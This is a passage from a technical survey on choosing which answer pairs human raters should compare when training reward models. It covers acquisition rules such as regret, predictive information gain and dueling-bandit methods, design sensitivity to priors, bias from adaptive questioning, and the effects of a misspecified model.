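Like the disagreement rule in Bıyık and colleagues' software library, this rule shows the user the best path under each of two plausible weight vectors. It picks the two vectors so that the best path under each would have high regret if the other vector were true. In the running example, it again selects a pair like C.

Wilde and colleagues compared the regret rule with information gain on simulated users, with ten questions per run and 200 runs per task. In a driving task with four features, information gain gave better estimates of the weights, but both rules led to equally good driving. In a navigation task with 19 weights, both rules gave poor estimates, but the regret rule found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions, while information gain still had an average path error of about 0.15 after eight. The regret rule's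 questions were also easier in the driving task, where simulated users answered 94% of them correctly, compared with 84% for information gain.

A ratio of costs is an awkward measure for preference data because adding a constant to every reward changes the ratio without changing any of the choices. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead used the difference in reward, as Wilde and colleagues had suggested, and found that the rule performed worse than they had reported.

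Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the developers say which differences between reward functions matter. The developers supply an alignment function f(w, w′), which is high when two sets of weights agree in the relevant respect, such as how they rank a given set of behaviours. The best question is the one after which two random draws from the updated beliefs agree most on average:

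score(Q) = Σ_q E[P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | w)],

where q runs over the possible replies, and w and w′ are independent draws from current beliefs. The developers can reuse one set of draws for every candidate question. If f is minus the squared difference between the two predicted score gaps, averaged over the pairs of interest, the score is minus twice the expected variance of those gaps, so the rule becomes a Bayesian form of V-optimality. Information gain is another special case. It treats all weights alike, including those that affect only a handful of behaviours.

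Ellis and colleagues tested the idea where the learned reward had to work in a new setting. In one task, the reward was learned from questions about a Sawyer robot arm feeding a patient, then used on a different arm. In another, it was learned from comments on a veterinary forum and used to judge writing on a philosophy forum. Their method beat information gain in both tasks and in a synthetic one. All the users were simulated, and about 95% of their replies agreed with the true reward. The method also used examples from the new setting, which information gain doesn't use, so the results mainly show how much such examples help.

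### Information about the predictions that matter

Developers may know which answers the reward model will judge without knowing what decisions will follow. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, propose the expected predictive information gain for this case. It measures how much a label on pair z reduces uncertainty about the choice y* that a rater would make on a random target pair z*:

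EPIG(z) = E_{z*}[ H(y*) − E_y[H(y* | y)] ].

*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) attributes the quantity to David MacKay, who introduced it in 1992 as the mean marginal information gain. It is the information-theoretic counterpart of V-optimality. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) connects it to a criterion based on Fisher information.

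Bickford Smith and colleagues show that information about the parameters can be useless for prediction. If someone measures an unknown curve at more points, each further away, the information about the whole curve grows without limit, while the information about a fixed stretch near the origin shrinks to zero. In their classification experiments, choosing by ordinary information gain worked less well as the pool grew, because a bigger pool holds more oddities and the rule tends to select them. The problem is smaller for linear models, whose weights and predictions are closely tied, but it remains if the pool varies in ways that deployed answers do not.

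Suppose an editing program gives every deployed answer the same tone. The table compares the pairs with and without this program. For the predictive gain, half of the target pairs are like B and half are like D.

| Pair | Information gain (bits) | EVOI, tone free | EVOI, tone fixed | Predictive gain, tone fixed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, near-copy | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | under 0.00001 |
| B, predicted clear win | 0.0194 | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 |
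| C, unknown taste | 0.1352 | 0.207 | 0 | 0 |
| D, known indifference | 0.0018 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | under 0.00001 |

Pair C still has by far the highest information gain, but with the tone fixed it has no value for the decision and no predictive gain. *When, Where, How* (2026), which applies predictive gain to models for tabular data, notes that the gain is zero exactly when no possible label would change the target prediction. No label on C would change it here because the developers' beliefs about the three weights are independent. If they thought that raters who like a formal tone also care more about correctness, they would learn something about B from a label on C.

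The last two columns differ on which comparison to show raters instead. Predictive gain is highest for B, since a label there improves the forecast of how often raters will prefer the more correct answer. That forecast never changes which answer the developers deploy, so the value of information is highest for D. Predictive gain is the better guide if training will use the size of the score, and the value of information is better if the model will only pick answers.

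### Rules from dueling bandits

In a dueling bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses two options, learns only which one won, and tries to show good options along the way. Stanford's course contrasts this aim of managing uncertainty while earning reward with measurement, which aims to reduce uncertainty. The usual method is Thompson sampling, which draws one set of weights from the system's current beliefs and picks the best answer under those weights. The draws vary when beliefs are uncertain, so the system explores without a separate rule for exploration.

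*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) adapts several such rules to preference data and adds two new ones, double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) and DeltaUCB. The table applies these rules to a prompt with four answers, each either correct or wrong and either formal or casual, using the beliefs from the running example. Rules that need intervals use two standard deviations either side of the mean.

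| Rule | The two answers it picks | Pair in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | the best answer under each of two independent draws | both correct, different tone |
| Maximum uncertainty (InfoMax) | the pair with the widest interval for the chance of winning | both correct, different tone |
| MaxMinLCB | the answer with the best worst-case chance against any rival, and its most dangerous rival | both correct, different tone |
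| DRTS | the best answer under one draw and the worst under another | one correct, one wrong; tone may differ |
| DeltaUCB | the pair with the highest optimistic chance that the first wins | one correct, one wrong, both formal |

If both draws in double Thompson sampling name the same answer, the system has to draw again to get a pair.

DeltaUCB's choice exposes a weakness in how the pipeline measures uncertainty. The pipeline gives each answer its own interval, then subtracts the bottom of one from the top of the other to find the largest possible gap. When both answers are formal, the unknown value of formality is the same for both and cancels out, so the developers believe the gap is between 1 and 3. The pipeline misses this cancellation and allows a gap of 6.2.

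Best-arm designs use a fixed number of labels to maximise the chance of naming the best answer to each prompt. Scheid and colleagues considered this aim but preferred to minimise lost reward, because the two best answers can be arbitrarily close. They also point out that two excellent answers with similar features make a poor comparison, and that nobody is harmed if a paid rater reads two bad answers. A system that learns from its own users has to limit the bad answers it shows them, which is why bandit rules keep returning to good answers.

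### Three different goals

These rules can contradict each other because they serve different purposes. To find the best of the four answers, the developers need only learn which tone raters prefer. They can learn this from labels on pairs like C, and they need no more labels once the sign of the weight is clear.

To rank all four answers, which is close to Zhao and Jun's goal, the developers must also know whether a correct answer in the wrong tone beats a wrong answer in the right tone. That depends on the size of the tone weight as well as its sign. A rule that stops when it has found the best answer can leave this question unanswered, even though reinforcement learning also uses the scores of mediocre answers.

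Producing data that trains a good policy, meaning the language model itself, is different again. Direct preference optimization starts from a model identical to the original, so its implied forecast is 50% for every pair. By the gradient formula for logistic regression, the average first push from a pair with a true score gap of g is proportional to

(σ(g) − ½) z.

The factor is 0.38 at a gap of 2 and 0.025, fifteen times smaller, at a gap of 0.1. Pair B is therefore a useful training example, even though the developers learn almost nothing new from its label. They already know that raters prefer correct answers, but the language model does not yet write them more often.

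This helps explain why Melikidze and colleagues found that double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB located good answers, as intended, but produced worse training data for direct preference optimization than random pairs did. The researchers attribute the poor results to a lack of contrast, since the rules often paired two strong answers. DRTS and DeltaUCB are designed to pair a strong answer with a weak one.

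But if the winner is that predictable, the developers may not need to pay a rater. One baseline in the same study pairs answers from a small and a large Qwen 3 model and assumes that the large model's answer is better. This baseline worked well for direct preference optimization but worse than random pairs for training a reward model. Developers could sensibly use assumed labels for contrasts like B and save the raters for questions like C, but the study did not test such a mixture.

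### Unknown uses, short horizons and moving targets

All of these criteria require someone to say what the reward model is for, and developers often don't know. Bernardo's case for information gain rested on this kind of ignorance. But developers can include their doubt in the calculation. Suppose they think there is a probability q that the editing program will be dropped and tone will matter. Pair C is then worth 0.207q, which exceeds the 0.0025 for pair D when q is above about 1.2%, so never asking about tone is justified only if they are nearly certain it is irrelevant. Predictive gain requires even less, only unlabelled examples of the target pairs. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that sampling these from the pool itself can work well when nothing better is available.

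A more technical objection is that looking only one label ahead can miss the value of several labels together. Suppose the developers expect raters to like a formal tone, with a mean weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If one rater prefers the casual answer, the mean falls to 0.41, and the developers still choose formal. After two such replies the mean is zero, and only a third makes casual the better choice. One or two labels are therefore worth nothing, while three are worth about 0.019 and perfect knowledge is worth 0.083. Developers who followed a rule that looks one label ahead would never start asking. In Viappiani and Boutilier's example with heavy noise, five of the ten possible pairs likewise have no value as a single question.

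Planning the best sequence of questions is not a practical fix, since Bıyık and colleagues note that it is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Valuing a whole batch at once is easier, and vendors deliver labels in batches anyway. Under a normal approximation, 25 labels on this question are worth about 0.06, which is most of what perfect knowledge would bring. Information gain and predictive gain don't stall in this way, because they count any change in belief, even one too small to alter the decision.

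The most serious difficulty for language models is that training on the reward changes which answers matter, so the value of a question depends on how far the developers intend to optimise. Reinforcement learning can magnify the effect of even a small weight, such as the one on bullet points, which makes asking about it more valuable. A label on D is worth 0.0025 when the deployed answers differ by one unit in bullet points. If training can push the language model 10 units in either direction, the options lie 20 units apart, and a label on a pair that differs by 20 units is worth about 0.6, which is about three times the value of pair C when tone is free.

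They can respond by drawing the target answers from the model in training, refreshing them as it changes, and adding some from more heavily optimised versions. Ellis and colleagues' results suggest that this would help if the samples resemble what the final model writes. But the target setting in their experiments was fixed and known in advance, whereas a language model's answers change during training in response to the reward learned from the labels. Wilde and colleagues also found that such learning does not always carry over to new settings. In their driving task, the path error in the training scenario predicted the error in new scenarios, with a correlation of 0.92. In the navigation task, where each weight concerned one area of the map, there was no correlation.

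## Dependence on the prior and on early estimates

The value of a comparison depends on the weights θ it is meant to measure, because its Fisher information includes the factor p(1 − p), which depends on θ. Developers would need to know θ to work out the best comparisons exactly, but they are collecting comparisons because they don't know it. Statisticians call a design based on a guess of θ locally optimal, because it is best only if the guess is correct.

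### How the best pairs change with the scores

Suppose three answers have scores 2g, g and 0, and developers want to estimate the scores themselves rather than weights on features. When g is close to zero, the D-optimal design splits the labels equally among the three pairs. As g grows, raters agree more about the best and worst answers, so the design gives that pair fewer labels. At g = 1.06, raters prefer the best answer to the middle one 74% of the time and to the worst one 89% of the time. Above that value, the design gives the best-worst pair no labels, and developers can estimate the gap between those two answers by adding their gaps to the middle one.

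In *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model*, Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019) analyzed the case of four answers, which form six pairs. In one of their examples, the scores are in the proportions 5, 4, 2 and 0.

| Gap between best and worst answer | Pairs in the D-optimal design |
|---|---|
| up to about 1.75 | all six |
| 1.75 to 2.6 | five |
| 2.6 to 3.6 | four |
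| above 3.6 | three, each between neighbours in the ranking |

They also prove that whenever a D-optimal design uses the fewest possible pairs, those pairs form a chain. So with four or more answers, comparing each answer only with one fixed reference answer is never D-optimal, whatever the scores. Such complete results are rare, and the review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) judged general results difficult to obtain for designs with more than two factors.

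A chain works well only if developers have the order right. If neighboring answers' scores are 3 apart and developers swap the top two of three answers in their guess, they will compare the best answer with each of the other two and need 4.3 times as many labels as the D-optimal design. Dividing the labels equally among all three pairs would require 1.4 times as many. For four answers, Kahle and colleagues find that equal division in their example needs at most about twice as many labels as the D-optimal design, even when the scores are very far apart.

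### Guessing the scale of the reward

An error in the size of the weights can be just as damaging. For a single feature with weight b, a pair with score gap u gives information about b in proportion to u²p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.439 when u is 2.40, as derived in the section on close comparisons. A designer with a guess for b picks the pair that would have a gap of 2.40 if the guess were right. If the true weight is k times the guess, the real gap is 2.40k. The design's efficiency, its information as a share of the best possible, is then u²p(1 − p)/0.439 with u = 2.40k.

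| True weight ÷ guess | Real score gap | Raters who prefer the better answer | Efficiency | Labels for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 0.6 | 65% | 19% | 1,215 |
| ½ | 1.2 | 77% | 58% | 391 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 92% | 100% | 228 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 99.2% | 42% | 536 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 99.99% | 1.4% | 15,990 |

Making the gap too wide can lose far more information than making it too narrow, because u² and p(1 − p) change at different speeds. When the gap is narrow, p(1 − p) stays near one quarter and the information falls with the square of the gap, so halving the gap again divides the information by at most four. As the gap widens, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly as e⁻ᵘ, which soon outweighs the growth in u². Going from 4.8 to 9.6 divides the information by 30. At 9.6, only about one label in 15,000 would go to the worse answer, so a thousand labels would probably be unanimous, and then no finite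 value of b would fit them best.

Errors of this size do happen, as in the Leeds parking survey, where the weights fitted to the new questions were about a third of those from the standard design. In the one-feature example, a true weight one third of the guess reduces efficiency to 31%.

### Hedging, warm-up rounds and sequential updating

Developers can hedge by choosing a design that works tolerably well for many values of θ. A prior-averaged design maximises the average logarithm of the information over their beliefs. With one weight, this is the same as averaging the D criterion over the prior. A minimax design maximises the worst efficiency within a stated range, without using probabilities. The table shows both designs for the example, assuming the true weight could be anywhere from a quarter of the guess to four times the guess. The average gives equal probability to the five cases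 shown.

| True weight ÷ guess | Trust the guess (intended gap 2.40) | Prior-averaged (1.50) | Minimax (1.74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 19% | 8% | 10% |
| ½ | 58% | 28% | 36% |
| 1 | 100% | 77% | 88% |
| 2 | 42% | 92% | 80% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 20% | 10% |

Both designs use a narrower gap than 2.40, because too wide a gap wastes more labels than too narrow a one. If the guess was right, the prior-averaged design needs 31% more labels and the minimax design 14% more. Neither does well at both ends of the range, because no single gap suits every scale. Splitting the labels evenly between intended gaps of 0.8 and 6 keeps efficiency at about 25% or higher across the range, but if the guess was right, this takes nearly four times as many labels as needed. All these designs are less sensitive to the guess, but they still depend on someone's choice of range or prior.

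Developers can replace the guess with data from a warm-up round. Kahle and colleagues suggest a screening experiment that roughly estimates the parameters, followed by the design that is optimal for those estimates. In the one-feature example, suppose developers spend 100 labels on pairs with an intended gap of 1. The standard error is then about 23% of the true weight if the guess was right, 19% if the true weight is four times the guess, and 81% if it is a quarter of the guess. In the first two cases, the 100 labels are enough to design the rest of the data collection, because an error of 20% in the next guess still leaves an efficiency above 93%. In the third, developers need a longer warm-up. The warm-up labels also count towards the final estimate.

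Sequential updating, the usual loop of labelling and refitting, extends this to every round. In the one-feature example, it corrects overly wide gaps quickly because near-unanimous answers raise the estimate of b, which narrows the next gap. Its drawbacks are repeated training and having to wait for each batch before ordering the next.

Updating does not correct a confident mistake in the prior if that mistake keeps the method from choosing the comparisons that would reveal it. In the running example, developers believe that the weight on bullet points is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose the true weight is 1. If the other estimates stay near their starting values, selection by D gain would collect roughly 400 labels on pairs like C and 360 on pairs like B before choosing its first pair like D. About 460 labels on pairs like D would then move the estimate only halfway to the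 true weight. Random selection from a pool with equal numbers of each kind would have put about 190 of the first 760 labels on pairs like D. Raters would have agreed on about 73% of them, a rate too high to mistake for indifference.

A simple protection is to choose some of the pairs at random in every round. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) uses this random selection to prove that beliefs about the scores converge to the true scores, even when earlier answers determine which pairs come next. But this is a long-run guarantee, and it doesn't establish how many labels it takes to overcome a bad prior.

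### How adaptive questions biased a market research method

When early answers determine later questions, errors in the early answers also affect which questions people see. Hauser and Toubia studied this in Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, a commercial method which keeps choosing pairs of products that a person's previous answers suggest are equally attractive. In Hauser and Toubia's simulations, these balanced rating questions were inefficient.

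In one simulation, 1,000 respondents all had the same weights on ten features, ranging from 10 to 100. Each answered 20 rating questions with unbiased errors. The estimates were too high for every weight, and the percentage error was largest for the small ones. A weight of 10 was estimated at 11.8, which is 18% too high, while a weight of 100 was estimated at 111.6, which is 12% too high. After rescaling, the two smallest weights were still 5.6% too large relative to the rest. One of these was the weight on price, so the survey understated what customers would pay for the other features.

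The cause is a winner's curse. Among many candidate questions, one has the smallest predicted gap partly because the estimates understate its gap by chance. The answer then tends to show a wider gap than predicted, and the estimates move up.

In a two-feature example of this mechanism, the true weights are w₁ = 15 and w₂ = 10, and each rating has an error with a standard deviation of 20.

1. The first question compares a product that has only feature 1 with one that has only feature 2. The answer is w₁ − w₂ + e.
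2. If the answer is positive, feature 2 looks less valuable, so the most balanced next question measures w₂ on its own. The estimate of w₁ is that measurement plus the first answer. Since this happens only when e is above −5, the error in it is positive on average.
3. If the answer is negative, the next question measures w₁ instead, and the estimate of w₂ is that measurement minus the first answer. This happens only when e is below −5, so subtracting it inflates w₂.

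Averaged over both cases, the upward bias is the same for the two weights because e has a mean of zero. Here it is 7.7, or 52% of the larger weight but 77% of the smaller.

Hauser and Toubia tested this explanation by keeping the adaptively chosen questions but drawing new errors for the answers. The bias disappeared, so it came from earlier errors influencing which questions were asked next, not from the questions themselves. The bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions before levelling off, so asking a few more questions would not have reduced it.

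The evidence from real respondents is less clear. In a survey about laptop bags, 80 people answered adaptive questions and 88 answered a fixed set. The weights averaged 42% higher in the adaptive group, and the estimated value of a handle was $28, compared with $16 in the fixed group. But the groups contained different people, and the tendency for small weights to be inflated most was not statistically significant.

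### Why shrinkage failed, and what the full likelihood can fix

Shrinkage pulls each person's estimates towards the population average, which usually makes them more accurate, but a second bias affected it here. When people differ, the method selects questions about a feature mainly for respondents who value it less than the alternative, because those questions are more balanced for them. In the two-feature case without response errors, if each weight is spread evenly within δ of the same mean, the average second answer is δ/3 too low. In a larger simulation with varied respondents, the estimated population averages were 41% too low. Shrinking individual estimates towards averages that are too low does not remove the bias, and Hauser and Toubia found that the population averages from a method that uses shrinkage were also significantly too low.

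A reply published in 2007, *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, argued that the adaptive choice of questions can be ignored once the data are in. The probability of everything the survey recorded is

Πᵢ P(yᵢ | zᵢ, θ) × Πᵢ P(zᵢ | earlier questions and answers).

If the selection rule uses only recorded data, θ does not appear in the second product. The likelihood, and so the posterior, is the same as if someone had fixed the questions in advance.

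This argument is correct, but it does not contradict the winner's curse. Hauser and Toubia hold the true weights fixed and average over many surveys. In the two-feature case, their estimates use every answer and are the maximum likelihood estimates if the errors are normal, yet they are 7.7 too high on average. A Bayesian estimate avoids systematic error only on average over weights drawn from its prior, so the prior has to be right. Using the full likelihood therefore removes the need to model how the questions were chosen, but the estimate still depends on the prior.

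*Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* (Danaf, Guevara and colleagues, 2020) gives two conditions under which estimates at least approach the truth as data accumulate, for surveys and recommender systems whose users differ in taste. The first questions must not depend on the user's tastes, and the estimation must use all the answers. Hauser and Toubia's simulations broke the second condition. Respondents first rated the importance of each feature, and these ratings guided the choice of questions. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* notes that the estimation left the ratings out, which may be why shrinkage failed. The second condition matters most for systems that adapt questions to each user. Developers who fit one reward function to everybody's labels face less risk from discarding an early batch.

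The bias also does not always appear when people choose between products. Hauser and Toubia tested a different adaptive rule, which picks choice questions that quickly narrow down the plausible weights. The rule showed no significant bias compared with fixed questions, and its D-efficiency was 3% higher.

Adaptive selection can distort how good a ranking appears, even when the ranking is reasonable. Examiners who mark essays by comparing pairs often report a reliability coefficient, which estimates how much of the spread in scores is real. *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can push this coefficient above 0.8 even when the judgements are random. One likely reason is that an essay that wins its first comparisons by luck is then paired with other highly placed essays, and can stay near the top by winning half of those comparisons.

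Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same inflation with real judges. The adaptive study reported a reliability of 0.97, but the figure was 0.82 when judges compared every essay in a subset with every other. A non-adaptive study had a reliability of 0.70, yet its scores agreed slightly better with examiners' marks than the adaptive study's scores did. The safe way to evaluate a reward model is to measure its accuracy on a separate set of randomly chosen pairs.

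### Estimating uncertainty in a neural reward model

Most of the criteria need a distribution over θ as well as a best guess. A linear reward model with a few features provides a usable one through the Laplace approximation. A neural network does not, because very different settings of its weights can fit the same labels, nobody has real prior beliefs about individual weights, and exact inference over millions of them is impractical. Developers use substitutes:

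- An ensemble needs a separate training run for every member, so it usually has only about five.
- Dropout trains one network and switches off random parts of it to produce varied predictions.
- A last-layer Gaussian fits a normal distribution to the final weights only. It is cheap, but it misses any uncertainty about the features.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, propose a method based on the Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. They first train the network on eight labelled pairs and record how its weights move during training. The 200 main directions of that movement define a small space, and the filter keeps a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ over positions in it. After each answer y it updates the mean to

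μ + K(y − p̂), with K = ΣHᵀ(HΣHᵀ + V)⁻¹,

where p̂ is the predicted preference and H measures how p̂ responds to small movements in the space. The filter then reduces Σ to match, without retraining on old labels.

Zhou and Biyik fix V, the assumed variance of the rater's answer, at 0.07. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this variance falls from 0.25 at even odds towards zero as the winner becomes clearer. The filter therefore gives close comparisons too much weight and clear ones too little. Zhou and Biyik report that performance is sensitive to V and the other noise settings. The model improved for a few labels and then got worse when the initial distribution was broad and V was small, and it barely learned when the distribution was narrow and V was large.

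They compared the filter with four other methods on 12 simulated control tasks. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units. Each method used information gain to choose 60 pairs from a pool of 150,000. A program labelled the pairs and got roughly 5% to 15% wrong. The scores below summarise how well each model predicted new preferences throughout learning.

| Method | Gain from choosing pairs rather than drawing them at random | p-value of that gain | Lead of the Kalman filter over the method, both choosing pairs |
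|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 | below 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.25 |
| Laplace, whole network | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| Sampling, last layer only | 0.03 | below 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Kalman filter | 0.01 | 0.077 | – |

The Kalman filter predicted preferences best, although its lead over last-layer sampling was not significant. It took 12 minutes, while last-layer sampling took 13 hours. Choosing its pairs barely improved its predictions. With random pairs, it would still have been about 0.04 ahead of an ensemble that chose its own, so in these tasks how the model learned from its labels mattered more than which labels it had. Neither the filter nor last-layer sampling did better with pairs chosen by entropy or disagreement than with random pairs.

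Agents trained on the various reward models performed about equally well, so the differences in prediction also had little effect on behaviour. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the filter would work for reward models the size of large language models.

Zhou and Biyik also repeated the comparison with labels from crowd workers. None of the five methods predicted these preferences well, and none did better with chosen pairs than with random ones. They suspect that the workers wanted different things, in which case no single reward function could fit their choices, however well a method estimates its uncertainty.

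## When the model of the rater or of the reward is wrong

The model may be misspecified for Zhou and Biyik's crowd workers, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces how they actually choose. A wrong prior does less lasting harm than a misspecified model, because enough labels of the right kind will correct the prior but no number of labels will correct the model.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that misspecification hurts active selection twice, because the same model chooses the data and then interprets them. Huan and colleagues give the model both jobs in their definition of the field: it simulates what might happen in each candidate experiment and assesses what the results would add. If developers draw pairs at random from those the reward model will later judge, even a wrong model learns roughly the best approximation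 it can give for those pairs, but if the model picks the pairs, it learns the best approximation for its own picks, which may be quite different.

### A straight line fitted to a curved reward

Suppose that raters like detail, but only up to a point. Each answer has a detail score x from 0 to 5, and its true reward is 2x − 0.5x². The reward rises from 0 to a peak of 2 at x = 2, then falls to −2.5 at x = 5. The developers fit a straight line, r = bx, so their reward model lacks the x² term. Nearly all of their language model's answers have detail scores of 0, 1 or 2.

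At the start, the sign of b is unknown, so the model predicts a 50% chance for each answer in every pair, and D-optimality picks the pair with the largest difference in detail, 5 against 0. Raters prefer the less detailed answer 92% of the time, and the estimate of b settles at −0.5. The same pair still has the highest D gain at that estimate, because its predicted gap of 2.5 is close to 2.40, the ideal for a single weight. The fit also appears perfect, since the model predicts the same 92% that raters produce.

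| Detail scores | Raters who prefer the more detailed answer | Forecast after labels on 5 against 0 only | Forecast after labels on the two ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 0 | 82% | 38% | 72% |
| 2 against 1 | 62% | 38% | 72% |
| 5 against 0 | 8% | 8% | 99% |

Training on the extreme pair makes the reward model order every ordinary pair incorrectly. Splitting the labels equally between the two ordinary pairs gives b = 0.94, which orders both correctly.

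Mixing in some ordinary pairs does not correct the fit. The extreme pair differs by five units, so each of its labels affects the fitted line much more than a label on an ordinary pair does. With 20% of the labels on ordinary pairs, the estimate of b is still −0.46, and it turns positive only when their share passes 91%. Developers can instead weight each label by how common that kind of pair is in deployment relative to the training data. Weighting brings the estimate back to 0.94, but here it discards the labels on the extreme pair, which used 80% of the budget.

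Ordinary pairs aren't always the right target either. With b = 0.94, reinforcement learning would push the language model towards a detail score of 5, where the true reward is −2.5. With b = −0.5, it would push the model towards 0, where the true reward is 0. The true reward peaks at a detail score of 2, which both miss, so in this example discovering that the line is wrong is more useful than choosing the best pairs for fitting a line.

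### Lapses, guesses and cycles

The model of the rater can also be wrong. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe the Bradley–Terry model as widely used, but they also call human feedback noisy, subjective and heterogeneous.

If raters answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the better answer never wins more than 95% of the time, however wide the gap. A plain Bradley–Terry fit then estimates a true gap of 1 as 0.89, but a true gap of 6 as only 2.9. This would matter little if it shrank every weight equally, but an active rule may choose pairs that differ more in one feature than in another. Suppose correctness has a true weight of 2 and raters see pairs that differ in it by three units, while formality has a true weight of 1 and raters see pairs that differ in it by one unit. The fitted weights are 0.97 for correctness and 0.89 for formality. The reward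 model therefore prefers an answer that is 1.5 units more formal to one that is one unit more correct, while raters prefer the more correct one.

Lapses also change which comparisons are most informative. A pair with a gap of 6 carries about 4% of the information predicted by the Bradley–Terry model, and the best gap for estimating a single weight falls from 2.40 to about 2.0. Developers can easily detect lapses by collecting a hundred labels on pairs with a gap of 6, which would produce about five upsets instead of none or one. They can then correct the model by adding the lapse rate to the likelihood.

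Raters may also guess when two answers are hard to tell apart, but the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 60% majority at a reward gap of 0.4. If raters guess at every gap below 0.5, labels on those pairs pull the estimated weight towards zero. Entropy sampling makes this worse because, among pairs that differ in one feature, it always picks the smallest difference, where the predicted split is closest to even, and so it keeps collecting guesses. D-optimality avoids this problem because it favours wider differences.

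Developers can measure how fast agreement falls by having several raters label the same pairs over a range of gaps. They probably should, because agreement in the Leeds parking survey apparently fell well short of the target.

Preferences can also be circular. Raters who judge each pair by whichever feature stands out may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that. Suppose each of these preferences has an 80% majority, and the first labels compare A with B and B with C. The fitted model then predicts that A beats C 94% of the time, although C actually wins 80% of the time. The D-optimal design for the fitted scores assigns no labels to A against C, the only comparison that would expose the mistake, because neighbouring answers' scores differ by 1.39 and the design drops the best-worst pair when this gap exceeds 1.06.

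### Keeping the chosen data close to the deployed data

Tang and colleagues analyse how a wrong model and a skewed choice of data combine. Let f* be the truth, f̄ the best approximation the model class offers for the deployed inputs, and f̂ the model that the developers actually fit. Averaged over deployed inputs, the squared error of f̂ is

E(f̄ − f*)² + E(f̂ − f̄)² + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)].

The first term is misspecification bias, which no amount of data can remove. The second term is estimation error, which depends on the training data. The cross term is positive when the two kinds of error tend to point the same way and negative when they partly cancel. Tang and colleagues call the positive case amplification and the negative case de-amplification.

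In the detail example, the true gaps of the ordinary pairs are 1.5 and 0.5. The slope with the smallest squared error is 1, which leaves a misspecification bias of 0.25. The slope of −0.5 from the extreme pair adds an estimation error of 2.25, for a total of 2.5. The cross term is zero, as it is for any model linear in its weights, because moving the best line slightly in either direction cannot reduce the squared error.

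Their bound on the error shows what drives it. With probability at least 1 − δ, if the average Â of (f̂ − f̄)(f̄ − f*) over the training inputs is not negative, the error is at most

C · [ B² + 128y² log(|F|/δ)/(3n) − √3 Â ].

Here B is the largest misspecification error at any input, y bounds the outcomes, |F| is the number of models in the class and n is the number of observations. C is the largest ratio between how often an input appears in deployment and how often it appears in training. C multiplies the rest of the bound, including the misspecification error that more data can't reduce. If developers never show raters a kind of pair that the reward model will later judge, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. If they draw a fifth of their pairs at random from those the model will judge in deployment, C is at most 5.

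The bound is too loose for setting budgets. With ten observations, two candidate models and 95% confidence, its middle term alone is about 16y², while the squared error cannot exceed 4y².

Tang and colleagues turn the analysis into two selection criteria. The simpler one multiplies expected information gain by

1 − λ · (mismatch after adding the input) / (mismatch before),

where the mismatch is a standard distance between the chosen inputs and a sample of deployed ones. At λ = 0 this is ordinary information gain. At λ = 1 an input scores above zero only if it brings the chosen data closer to the deployed data. The fuller criterion, R-IDeA, adds a factor meant to find de-amplifying inputs. It trains a second model to fit the same data while disagreeing with the first, and favours inputs where the two are far apart.

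The argument for that extra factor is flawed because whether an input counts as de-amplifying depends on the signs of the two errors, while the factor measures only the size of a disagreement. Suppose the truth at some input is 0, the best model predicts 1, the current model predicts −3, and B is 1. The disagreement of 4 can pass the theorem's threshold even though the product of the errors is −4 and, according to the theorem, should be positive. In practice, the factor adds a bonus for disagreement between two fitted models, much as a small ensemble would.

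They tested the criteria in simulations where the fitted model was wrong on purpose:

- A straight line had to fit the curve 1 + 2x − 0.5x² on inputs from −4 to 4, with ten observations and 20 runs.
- A model of two signal sources assumed a background level of 0.1 and source strengths of 1, when the true values were all 0.4. It chose 30 places to measure.
- A drug model assumed two absorption routes when there was only one, and chose ten times for taking blood within 24 hours.

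R-IDeA had the lowest error in the main comparison of each test. In the curve test, ordinary information gain did worse than random selection, but all the methods had similar final errors when the correct quadratic model was used. This is fairly direct evidence that an informative design can do worse than random selection when the model is wrong.

The evidence for the explanation of R-IDeA's success is weaker. In the source and drug tests, R-IDeA chose the least representative inputs of any method, so closeness to the deployed data can't account for its success. In the curve test, the fitted model was a straight line, so the cross term over deployed inputs was zero and the gain must have come from smaller estimation error. R-IDeA's performance also depended a good deal on its settings. With λ at 0.25, it did worse than random selection in the drug test. Tang and colleagues have no method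 yet for choosing λ or the disagreement threshold.

### Planning for a worst case or a rival model

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, protect against errors they can't name. They imagine an opponent who may replace the model's joint distribution of parameters and answers with any other within a set distance of it, and they choose the experiment with the best worst case. The solution replaces expected information gain with

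−(α/(1 − α)) · log Σ_y ( E_θ[P(y | θ)^α] )^(1/α),

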